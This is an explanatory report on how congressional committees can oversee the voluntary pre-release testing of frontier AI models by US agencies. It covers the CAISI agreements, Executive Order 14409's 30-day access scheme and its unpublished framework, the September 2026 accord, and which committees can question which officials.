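# How Congress Oversees Executive-Branch AI Policy and the Voluntary Submission of AI Models

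## Congress, the executive branch and the testing of AI models

In the United States, companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) may give the government access to a model before they release it, but no federal law requires them to. This practice, called voluntary submission, is based on presidential orders and on agreements between the companies and federal agencies. The agencies that handle the models all belong to the executive branch, which answers to the President, and Congress wrote none of the terms. Congressional committees can still exercise oversight by asking which models the agencies test, what they find and what they do about it.

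### What oversight is

The Congressional Research Service, Congress's staff of analysts and lawyers, defines oversight in its *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) as the review, monitoring and supervision of federal agencies, programmes, activities and policy implementation. Televised hearings are a small part of this work. Committee staff call agency officials, members write letters asking for documents, and appropriations subcommittees question agency heads every year about their budgets. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reports on whether programmes work.

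Members of Congress oversee the executive branch for different reasons, which shape the questions they ask. Some want to know whether an agency is obeying the law or wasting money. Others are gathering material for a bill or seeking press coverage of an issue. Woodrow Wilson, then a scholar, supported this last purpose in 1885 when he ranked Congress's work of informing the public above its work of making laws.

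### Where the power to investigate comes from

The Constitution does not mention congressional oversight. Judges infer it from the powers the Constitution does grant, above all the power to make laws, reasoning that a legislature cannot legislate sensibly about things it knows nothing about. Congress also needs information to decide what agencies may spend, to create and abolish them and, through the Senate, to confirm their senior officials.

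Congressional investigation of the executive branch is older than the case law on it. In 1792 the House appointed a committee to investigate General Arthur St. Clair's defeat by a confederacy of American Indian tribes, in which he lost nearly 700 soldiers. Some members objected that the House had no authority to inquire into executive operations, but they lost the argument. President Washington and his cabinet concluded that he should hand over papers when the public good allowed it and withhold those whose disclosure would harm the public. In this case he cooperated, and the committee obtained documents from the War and Treasury departments and testimony from both secretaries. Washington's reservation is an early precedent for executive privilege, the President's claim to withhold certain internal communications from Congress and the courts. His cooperation is at least as good a precedent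 for a committee seeking information about classified tests of AI models, since the 1792 inquiry concerned a military operation.

The Supreme Court settled the principle in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), holding unanimously that the Senate could investigate how the Justice Department did its job because that was a subject "on which legislation could be had". A Senate committee wanted to know why the Attorney General had not prosecuted people involved in Teapot Dome, a scandal over bribes for leases on government oil reserves, and it had called his brother, a private citizen, to testify. A lower court had sided with the brother, reasoning that the senators were really putting the Attorney General on trial, which Congress may not do. Later cases kept the test broad. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court held that the power to investigate covers the administration of existing laws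 as well as "proposed or possibly needed statutes", and in 1975 it added that an inquiry doesn't need a predictable end result.

Congress has no general power to investigate private affairs, and every inquiry must serve some legislative purpose. The Congressional Research Service finds, though, that this requirement rarely restricts investigations of government operations.

The Court's loose test matters for AI because the oldest statutory description of oversight fits voluntary submission badly. In the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946, Congress told its committees to exercise "continuous watchfulness" over how agencies execute the laws, but no one is executing a law when a company lends a model to a government laboratory by agreement. The Court's test covers this case because Congress could plainly legislate on the testing of AI models, and members have introduced bills to do it. A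 committee therefore has a solid legal basis for asking how the voluntary tests work, even if it has no bill in hand. It can also point out that Congress pays the salaries of the people doing the testing.

### From the 2023 pledges to CAISI

In July 2023 President Biden announced that leading AI companies had promised to monitor themselves, with layers of protection against dangerous uses of their models. Sanger (2026) compares those pledges with the ones the companies made to President Trump three years later. He quotes Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 text and has since consulted for Anthropic and other AI firms. Buchanan says the White House recognised at the time that pledges alone would not be enough, so Biden followed them with an executive order.

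Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, was the closest the federal government has come to a compulsory scheme for frontier models in general. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information from industry for national defence. Companies training the largest models (the interim threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations) had to report on the training, on how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and on the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to release a model, so the order stopped well short of preclearance, a rule that a product may not go on sale until the government has reviewed or approved it.

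After the order, the Commerce Department opened the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. The institute tested models under agreements in which Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, each agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include every frontier company.

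Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, which they said hindered innovation, and Trump repealed it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The repeal ended the reporting requirement after less than fifteen months, without Congress ever having voted to create or end it.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST (2025), it was to be industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems. Voluntary agreements continued, with more companies. In June 2026 Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to models with strong cyber capabilities. In September six companies signed an accord at the White House, pledging internal controls and audits. The same day, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial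 intelligence" with "super intelligence", at least outside statutory documents, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CAISI now appears on its website as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the documents an investigator will ask for still carry the older name.

The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in emphasis from safety to security, along with the change in names. Safety includes whether a model's behaviour matches human values, while security includes protecting AI systems and critical infrastructure from attack. A committee that asks an agency about "AI safety testing" in 2026 may therefore get an accurate answer about cyberattacks but learn little about other risks.

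### Oversight without a statute

When Congress sets up a programme by law, it specifies what the agency must do, the deadlines and the funding, and it usually asks for reports. Members can then hold officials to those terms at hearings. An executive order, a written directive from the President to the agencies, gives members much less basis for holding officials to account, because the President's staff write it and he can change or withdraw it without anyone's approval.

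The June order left much undecided. According to the Congressional Research Service, it left officials to define the models it covers and relied on money that Congress had already appropriated for other work. It also created a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities and assigned it to the Treasury Department, which had not specifically requested funds for it for the 2027 fiscal year. Legislators normally have to settle such matters while drafting a bill, but here Congress has to get the answers from officials, who alone know them.

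Agreements with companies are even harder for Congress to see. An agency that issues a regulation ordinarily publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and must report it to Congress, which has a fast procedure for overturning it. An agreement between CAISI and one company ordinarily goes through neither step. Lawsuits over compulsory rules may also make an agency's reasoning public, but a company that dislikes a voluntary scheme can leave it instead of suing.

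In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz drew a distinction that helps explain the difficulty. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems by examining a sample of what agencies do. In "fire alarm" oversight, it relies on citizens, interest groups and journalists to notice and report problems. Fire alarms take little effort from Congress and often work well. In 2014 CNN and an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, reported long waiting times and deaths at veterans' hospitals, and Congress investigated and passed a law. But veterans and their families knew about the waits. When a government laboratory tests an unreleased model, the public sees nothing, and the people who know what happened are mostly officials and company employees.

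Some problems do become public through leaks. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. But a committee that waits for leaks will hear about disputes over who is in charge sooner than it hears that a test was too short or looked for the wrong thing. To learn about flaws like these, it has to review the testing regularly itself.

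### The agencies involved

Seven bodies matter most, and they sit in four different places. The table gives one task for each.

| Body | Where it sits | One task |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce Department, inside NIST | Leads the government's unclassified tests of AI models |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Commerce Department | Helps industry to develop voluntary technical standards |
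| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Executive Office of the President | Advises the President on science and technology |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Executive Office of the President | Coordinates national cybersecurity policy |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Defense Department | Leads work on the classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security | Issues binding security directives to civilian agencies |
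| Bureau of Industry and Security | Commerce Department | Licenses exports of sensitive technology, including advanced AI chips |

The organisation chart does not fully show who makes decisions about CAISI. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the news website The Information reported in October 2026 that Lutnick had, about six months earlier, invited Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the head of the cyber office, to co-manage CAISI. It also reported that three CAISI officials would move to the White House. If that is right, the director of NIST can formally answer for CAISI, but two presidential advisers know more about what it is doing.

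On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate AI policy across the government. Its charter includes considering whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group has 120 days to report to the President, which puts the deadline around the start of February 2027, after control of Congress will have changed.

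### Who holds power in Congress

Committees do most oversight. Each has a chair from the majority party, who controls the agenda, and a ranking member, the senior member of the minority, who can write letters and ask questions. Republicans hold the chairs in both chambers until January 3, 2027. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Republicans have called AI a priority over the past two years but have mostly supported innovation rather than safeguards.

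Democrats won both chambers in the elections of November 3, 2026. After a recount in Minnesota, they have 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173, according to CBS News' *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*. Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on December 12, and Republicans are favoured in both, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

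These large majorities will help Democrats more with investigations than with legislation. Trump can still veto bills, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. Democrats would need about 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Most bills also need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. An investigation does not need the president's signature. A committee majority can call hearings and, if an official refuses to come, issue a subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents. Democrats also have leverage through the annual spending bills, because Trump needs Congress to pass them.

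It is less certain whether they will use this power to investigate the testing of models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a crowded list of promised investigations, covering Nvidia and the sale of AI chips to China, data centres, surveillance, the ties between the White House and the industry, and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. It does not list government testing before release separately. Democrats also have not agreed on who would investigate it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. A new bipartisan AI caucus in the House has more than two dozen members and plans to help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction, but it is an informal group and cannot compel anyone to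 testify.

Government testing of AI models raises two questions. How does Congress find out what the executive branch does with the models companies choose to submit? And does voluntary submission give the government, including Congress, what it needs?

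## How companies submit models to the government

A company can show the government an unreleased model in two ways. It can sign an agreement with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, or use the scheme officials drew up under Executive Order 14409. The September accord covers how companies check their own models and does not require them to submit any to the government. The three arrangements have different members and terms, so an official asked vaguely about "voluntary testing" can truthfully answer about an arrangement the questioner did not mean.

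### Agreements with CAISI

The CAISI agreements go back to August 29, 2024, when CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The memoranda provided for access to new models and joint research on how to measure models' capabilities and risks and reduce those risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

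Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. By then, CAISI had renegotiated its two 2024 agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. An investigator who has only the 2024 memoranda therefore doesn't have the current terms.

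Under the current agreements, CAISI evaluates models before and after release and does research with the companies. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Testers learn little from a refusal when they want to know whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network, because a determined attacker may find a way around it. Staff from other agencies can join the evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

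CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations when it announced the May agreements, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not list the models, and its wording leaves open whether the total includes tests that CAISI ran after a model was on sale. NIST also did not say in its announcements how many days before release a company should provide a model, or what CAISI may do if it finds something alarming. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), officials were not blocking releases, but their reviews could affect how and when a model reached the public.

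In June 2026 the New York Times reported that the administration had emailed Meta to press it to submit its models, and that Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*. Meta had launched its Muse Spark model two months earlier. The company told Reuters that it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon. Meta has since attended a White House briefing on the voluntary framework and signed the September accord, but neither is an agreement with CAISI, and it is unclear whether Meta has signed one.

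### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The order that Trump signed on June 2 asks companies to give the government 30 days with their most capable models, down from 90 in a draft that Politico published on May 22 (PPC Land, 2026). Trump had cancelled a May 21 signing, which technology executives were due to attend, because he disliked the text, and he told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). PPC Land also cites a consultant who attributed the delay to pushback from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI.

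Section 3 of Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers testing. It gave the departments of the Treasury, Defense (which the order calls the Department of War) and Homeland Security 60 days to set up the scheme. Defense was to act through the NSA, and Homeland Security through CISA, its cybersecurity agency. The director of NIST had only a consulting role. The order does not mention CAISI, which had already run more than 40 evaluations, so CAISI has no assigned role in the scheme.

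The departments had to develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at advanced cyber operations, then set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The definition considers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it.

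**Designation.** The Director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. The wording is ambiguous, because "such a determination" could refer to the threshold, to the finding that a particular model exceeds it, or to both. The natural assumption is that the Director decides both, but a member of Congress can confirm who designated a given model by asking who signed the determination.

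Developers have to start the process. The framework lets them ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition, but nothing in section 3 lets the NSA demand an unreleased model to find out. The Director can't designate a model that nobody has shown to the government, at least not based on a test.

Once a model counts as covered, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The order requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, limits on use and disclosure, and safeguards against insiders who might leak or steal the model. These terms matter to companies because a frontier model is expensive to build and easy to copy once someone has its weights. The Congressional Research Service points out that storing sensitive details about several companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers. It also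 expects participating companies to face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

The developer and the government then choose together which organisations, known as trusted partners, will get the model early. Trump's stated aims were to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A bank or a water utility, for example, could use a powerful model to find and fix security holes in its own systems before criminals had an equally powerful tool. Trump did not name any partners in section 3, but in section 2 he told CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, which suggests who the candidates might be.

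The last clause of section 3 of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. A company can therefore decline to take part, or submit a model and release it whatever the testers find, without breaching the order.

The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, not their powers under other laws. For example, days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its most advanced models for foreign nationals. A President's order also cannot stop Congress from requiring preclearance by statute. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, so a company whose model leaked from a government network could not sue under the order. Officials do not have to report to Congress on any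 of this.

### When the 30 days run

Under the order, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that Trump's drafters regarded the government as the first of the trusted partners. Many accounts instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. For example, Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that laboratories had up to 30 days to submit models to the government before releasing them publicly.

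Suppose a company plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and utilities on March 1, 2027, and to the public on April 15. Under the order, the government's access would begin on January 30 at the earliest, 30 days before the banks and utilities receive the model. Counting back from the public release instead would incorrectly put the start of testing on March 16, about two weeks after they received it.

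January 30 is only the earliest date. The order sets a maximum lead time but no minimum, so a company could hand over the model on February 26 and still be within the order's terms, leaving testers three days. If the company skipped the partner release and went straight to the public, the order would give no clear date to count from.

A company can show the government a model earlier through CAISI, and NIST has not announced a 30-day limit for CAISI's agreements. If a company uses both routes, agencies may give different dates for when the government first had the model.

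### The framework that officials kept private

The 60 days ended on August 1, 2026. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that a White House official said on August 3 that the framework had been complete by the deadline, but the White House would not reveal its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft but apparently had not seen the finished version. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen details shortly before a briefing planned for August 4.

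Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies at the August 4 meeting. Accounts of it differ slightly. Forlini's sources mentioned a variety of smaller companies and described the document as a current draft. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites a source who said only a handful of firms were in the room when officials discussed the framework. She reports that the attendees agreed to the arrangement.

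Officials told the companies at the meeting that they would not publish the framework. They also said they would hold a public event to promote it later that month, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

Outsiders' knowledge of the framework's contents comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Three of them told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, that the framework would not apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and run them. Nolan's fuller definition is that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. Her source added that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

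If these accounts are right, officials have changed the scope of the scheme. Trump defined a covered model by its cyber capabilities and did not distinguish between open and closed models, so officials would have added the exemption for open models later, in a document the public cannot read. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the top American models in August, which may explain the exemption. The exemption also leaves out the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose open models, according to Nolan, worry Washington most, though these companies were perhaps unlikely to volunteer.

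Officials reportedly asked companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they intend to launch, instead of checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. The government learns more about what customers will get by testing a near-final version, but this leaves less time to fix a problem, and a company's own staff may have been using earlier versions for months by then. During the review, the models are to stay in high-security environments that log access in detail. Officials from several parts of the administration will conduct the review together. Another reported term is that "employees would be limited from accessing models", which seems to Nolan to mean that a company's own staff could not freely use the model during the review. That would be a substantial restriction, and a surprising one in a voluntary scheme, but the phrase is short and she received it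 second-hand.

The administration has given little explanation for the secrecy. An official told Axios that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", and the White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons. Trump's order classifies the benchmarking process, and there is a reasonable case for hiding the benchmark and the threshold, because a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. The case is much weaker for hiding the rules on how to apply, how long a review lasts and how the government must protect a company's property. The official's remark is useful to Congress because, if the framework is unclassified, the administration can't tell a committee that its members lack the clearance to read it.

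Secrecy also affects who takes part. Firms that missed the briefing may not opt in, because they know too little about the terms, people in the industry told Semafor. Companies that work with open weights are unsure whether they may submit a model, and some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

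Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Publishing the rulebook would help to test both complaints, which are nearly opposite.

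The White House had not released the framework by September 10 or said when it might, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had written to ask for it. There is no public sign that this had changed by early December.

The results, like the rules, are private. CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review or even confirm that one took place, so the public learns about submissions when a company chooses to mention them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model and that the process had been "productive". Google announced on July 21 that it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before release, and the government worked closely with OpenAI before the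 launch of GPT-5.6 on July 9, according to Forlini. Both dates were before officials had finished the framework, so the reviews must have followed other terms, perhaps those of the CAISI agreements.

### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six company leaders signed a one-page document titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which some reports call SpaceX or SpaceXAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft does have an agreement with CAISI, while Nvidia, mainly a chip maker, signed the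 accord but is not among the companies that NIST has named as CAISI's partners.

Each signatory promises four things, which Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* sets out almost word for word:

1. It will run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking or getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
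2. It will give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. It will work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls.
4. It will designate an independent committee of its board of directors to oversee the work and receive the reports.

The auditor examines the controls and reports to the board committee, and no reports go to the government or anyone else outside the company. However, the accord covers biological and chemical risks, which the June order's definition of a covered model leaves out, and it applies while a model is still in training.

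The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the accord's closing lines state that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Trump still opposes federal legislation.

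Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more hopeful, arguing that a company that breaks a public promise gives the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, grounds to act. That is possible, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a commitment as general as "robust internal controls". When reporters asked Trump about bad actors, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with them, and did not mention the commission.

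The companies accepted deadlines for their promises on December 3, 2026, at a meeting with members of the administration's AI task force, which makes the promises easier to check. The White House statement sets two deadlines, according to CNA (2026).

By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor. The companies are also to announce a process for setting up the controls that monitor models' alignment and keep models out of systems they should not enter.

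The companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. Each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review its compliance with the accord. This wording is weaker than the White House's statement that the signatories had "committed" to the standards. If a committee meets in late January, its auditor will have started work only a few weeks earlier, so the committee's first review can do little more than check whether the controls exist.

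Democrats take over the committees on January 3, between the two deadlines. By then it should be publicly known whether all six companies have hired an auditor. The announcements due by December 31 are the only part of the accord that outsiders can check without the companies' help.

### The three arrangements side by side

| | CAISI agreements | Voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 | September accord |
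|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI; Meta's position is unclear | Developers of covered frontier models that choose to; reportedly closed models only | Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| What the company hands over | Models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Access to the model, reportedly in a near-final version | Nothing to the government; an auditor examines its controls |
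| When | Before and after public release, with no announced number of days | For up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | During training and deployment; first deadlines on December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 |
| Who sees the result | CAISI and evaluators from other agencies; the developer gets feedback | Officials from several agencies; developers "as appropriate" | The company's internal team and board committee |
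| What follows a refusal | No announced penalty; officials pressed Meta by email | No penalty under the order | No enforcement mechanism; the Federal Trade Commission might act on a broken promise |

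## Choosing the committee, the official and the questions

An inquiry into a model starts with the arrangement under which the company submitted it, because that determines who has the records and which committee can ask for them. If CAISI tested the model under one of its agreements, the Commerce Department has the records. If the NSA designated the model under Executive Order 14409, the Defense Department has them, and many will be classified. Auditors' reports under the September accord stay inside the companies, so no agency official can produce them.

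### Which committee can call which official

The House and the Senate define their committees' jurisdictions in their rules. An official is more likely to cooperate with a committee that plainly oversees the agency, and a witness can challenge a committee that goes beyond its authority. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), the Supreme Court sided with a man who had refused to tell a House committee who bought his organisation's political books. The House had authorised the committee to study lobbying, and the Court did not read that to include selling books to the public.

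The table mostly follows the *AI Primer for Congress* (2025, updated May 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The people named are the senior Democrats on each committee in 2026.

| Agency or official | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, CAISI and OSTP | Commerce, Science and Transportation (Maria Cantwell) | Science, Space and Technology (Zoe Lofgren) |
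| CISA | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (Gary Peters) | Homeland Security (Bennie Thompson) |
| National Cyber Director | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security; Oversight |
| NSA | Armed Services (Jack Reed); Intelligence (Mark Warner) | Armed Services (Adam Smith); Intelligence (Jim Himes) |
| Treasury Department | Banking (Elizabeth Warren); Finance (Ron Wyden) | Financial Services (Maxine Waters) |
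| Bureau of Industry and Security, for export controls | Banking | Foreign Affairs (Gregory Meeks) |
| Any agency | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Oversight (Robert Garcia) |

Two kinds of committee oversee the NSA because it is both an intelligence agency and part of the Defense Department. The Intelligence committees are better suited to questions about the classified benchmark because their members and staff routinely handle classified material. The Senate Intelligence Committee also advanced the bill that set up the NSA's AI Security Center.

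House rules let the Oversight Committee investigate any matter, even one that belongs to another committee, so it is the natural fallback when no other committee will take up a question. But it has a long list of other matters to investigate. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) reports that Garcia, who is in line to chair it, plans to investigate the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein and the Trump family's business dealings.

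Cantwell is in line to chair Senate Commerce, Smith to chair House Armed Services and Lofgren to chair House Science, though no chairmanship is official until January 3. Lofgren named AI as one of her three legislative priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*. But the oversight she described mostly concerned cuts and changes to research funding, so anyone who wants her committee to examine CAISI's tests will have to make the case for it.

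Both committees with jurisdiction over OSTP have a precedent for questioning its director, Michael Kratsios. He testified to a Senate Commerce subcommittee in September 2025 (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-284*) and also testified in the House about the administration's AI Action Plan. At the House hearing, a lawmaker noted that the plan gave CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models and that OSTP would oversee the plan's implementation, according to a Tech Policy Press transcript. Members can therefore ask Kratsios, as well as the director of NIST, about CAISI. This matters if Kratsios helps manage CAISI, as The Information reported.

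### How matters fall between committees

Congressional committees could question all the officials involved, get accurate answers, and still not learn who decided to exempt open-weight models from the voluntary framework. Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to draft the framework and to consult the director of NIST. If House Science called the NIST director, he could answer that he was only consulted. If House Homeland Security called the head of CISA, he could reply that three departments agreed on the text together. The Treasury Secretary could refer technical questions to the NSA, and the NSA could offer to discuss them in a classified session with the Intelligence Committee.

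The Commerce Department's June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models split oversight between House committees in another way. Officials used export controls, which fall under the Foreign Affairs Committee, but cited a security flaw in the models as the reason. Foreign Affairs can examine the legal basis, while the Science Committee knows CAISI's testers best.

A dispute over Nvidia shows that committees can also lose track of a matter through politics. House investigators arranged to question Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its general counsel in private on December 1 and 2, 2026, about how the company's chips had reached China. In late November the plan included the Intelligence, Foreign Affairs and China select committees. The Intelligence Committee then dropped out, and several Democrats said their party had no part in the decision (Solender and Curi, 2026, *House Democrats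 fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee*). Himes blamed Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chair (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Himes argued that the committee was uniquely placed to question Huang because it receives regular intelligence briefings. The same could happen with a covered frontier model if the members who had read the NSA's assessment were absent when colleagues questioned the officials who acted on it.

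Committees can cover such gaps by acting together, without a new body. On November 24, the senior Democrats on four House committees (Energy and Commerce, Foreign Affairs, Judiciary and Oversight) wrote jointly to Trump about Huang and asked for answers by December 8. Once they are chairs, the same four could send a joint request about model testing and back it with subpoenas.

### The dispute over a separate AI committee

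Some members want a single committee for AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led the House's bipartisan AI task force, pushed for a select committee (one that a chamber creates for a particular subject) in February 2025. He told Axios (2025) that existing committees were resisting because they thought he wanted to steal their jurisdiction, which he denied. Democrats raised the idea again the following year, and incoming Democratic chairs are making the same objection.

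House Democrats already have a party commission on AI, with Representative Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, as ex officio co-chairs, according to Lofgren's office. The commission is meant to build expertise, but as a party body it cannot compel anyone. Earlier working groups and task forces produced proposals and road maps but no laws, as the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports.

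In the Senate, the question became part of the contest for majority leader. On November 19, 2026, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who had not endorsed either candidate, wrote to both asking them to consider a select committee with the "power and resources" to keep up with AI. He said it could complement the existing committees (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer, replied with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee of both chambers. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen also wanted to strengthen the existing committees' oversight of the industry. His joint committee would not take over their legislative work, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026).

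Senators who lead committees were less enthusiastic. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of Senate Commerce, said a plan to take AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Wyden, the incoming chairman of Finance, wanted to see specifics, and Bernie Sanders, who expects to lead the health and labour committee, did not endorse the idea. Schumer won the leadership vote on December 1 and has not taken a position on a joint committee. His spokeswoman had said he was developing an AI agenda with the incoming committee heads, which suggests he will leave the work with them.

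Procedure also favours the existing committees. The House can create a select committee by a simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster the resolution, so the 56 Democrats would need four Republican votes. A joint committee would need both chambers to agree.

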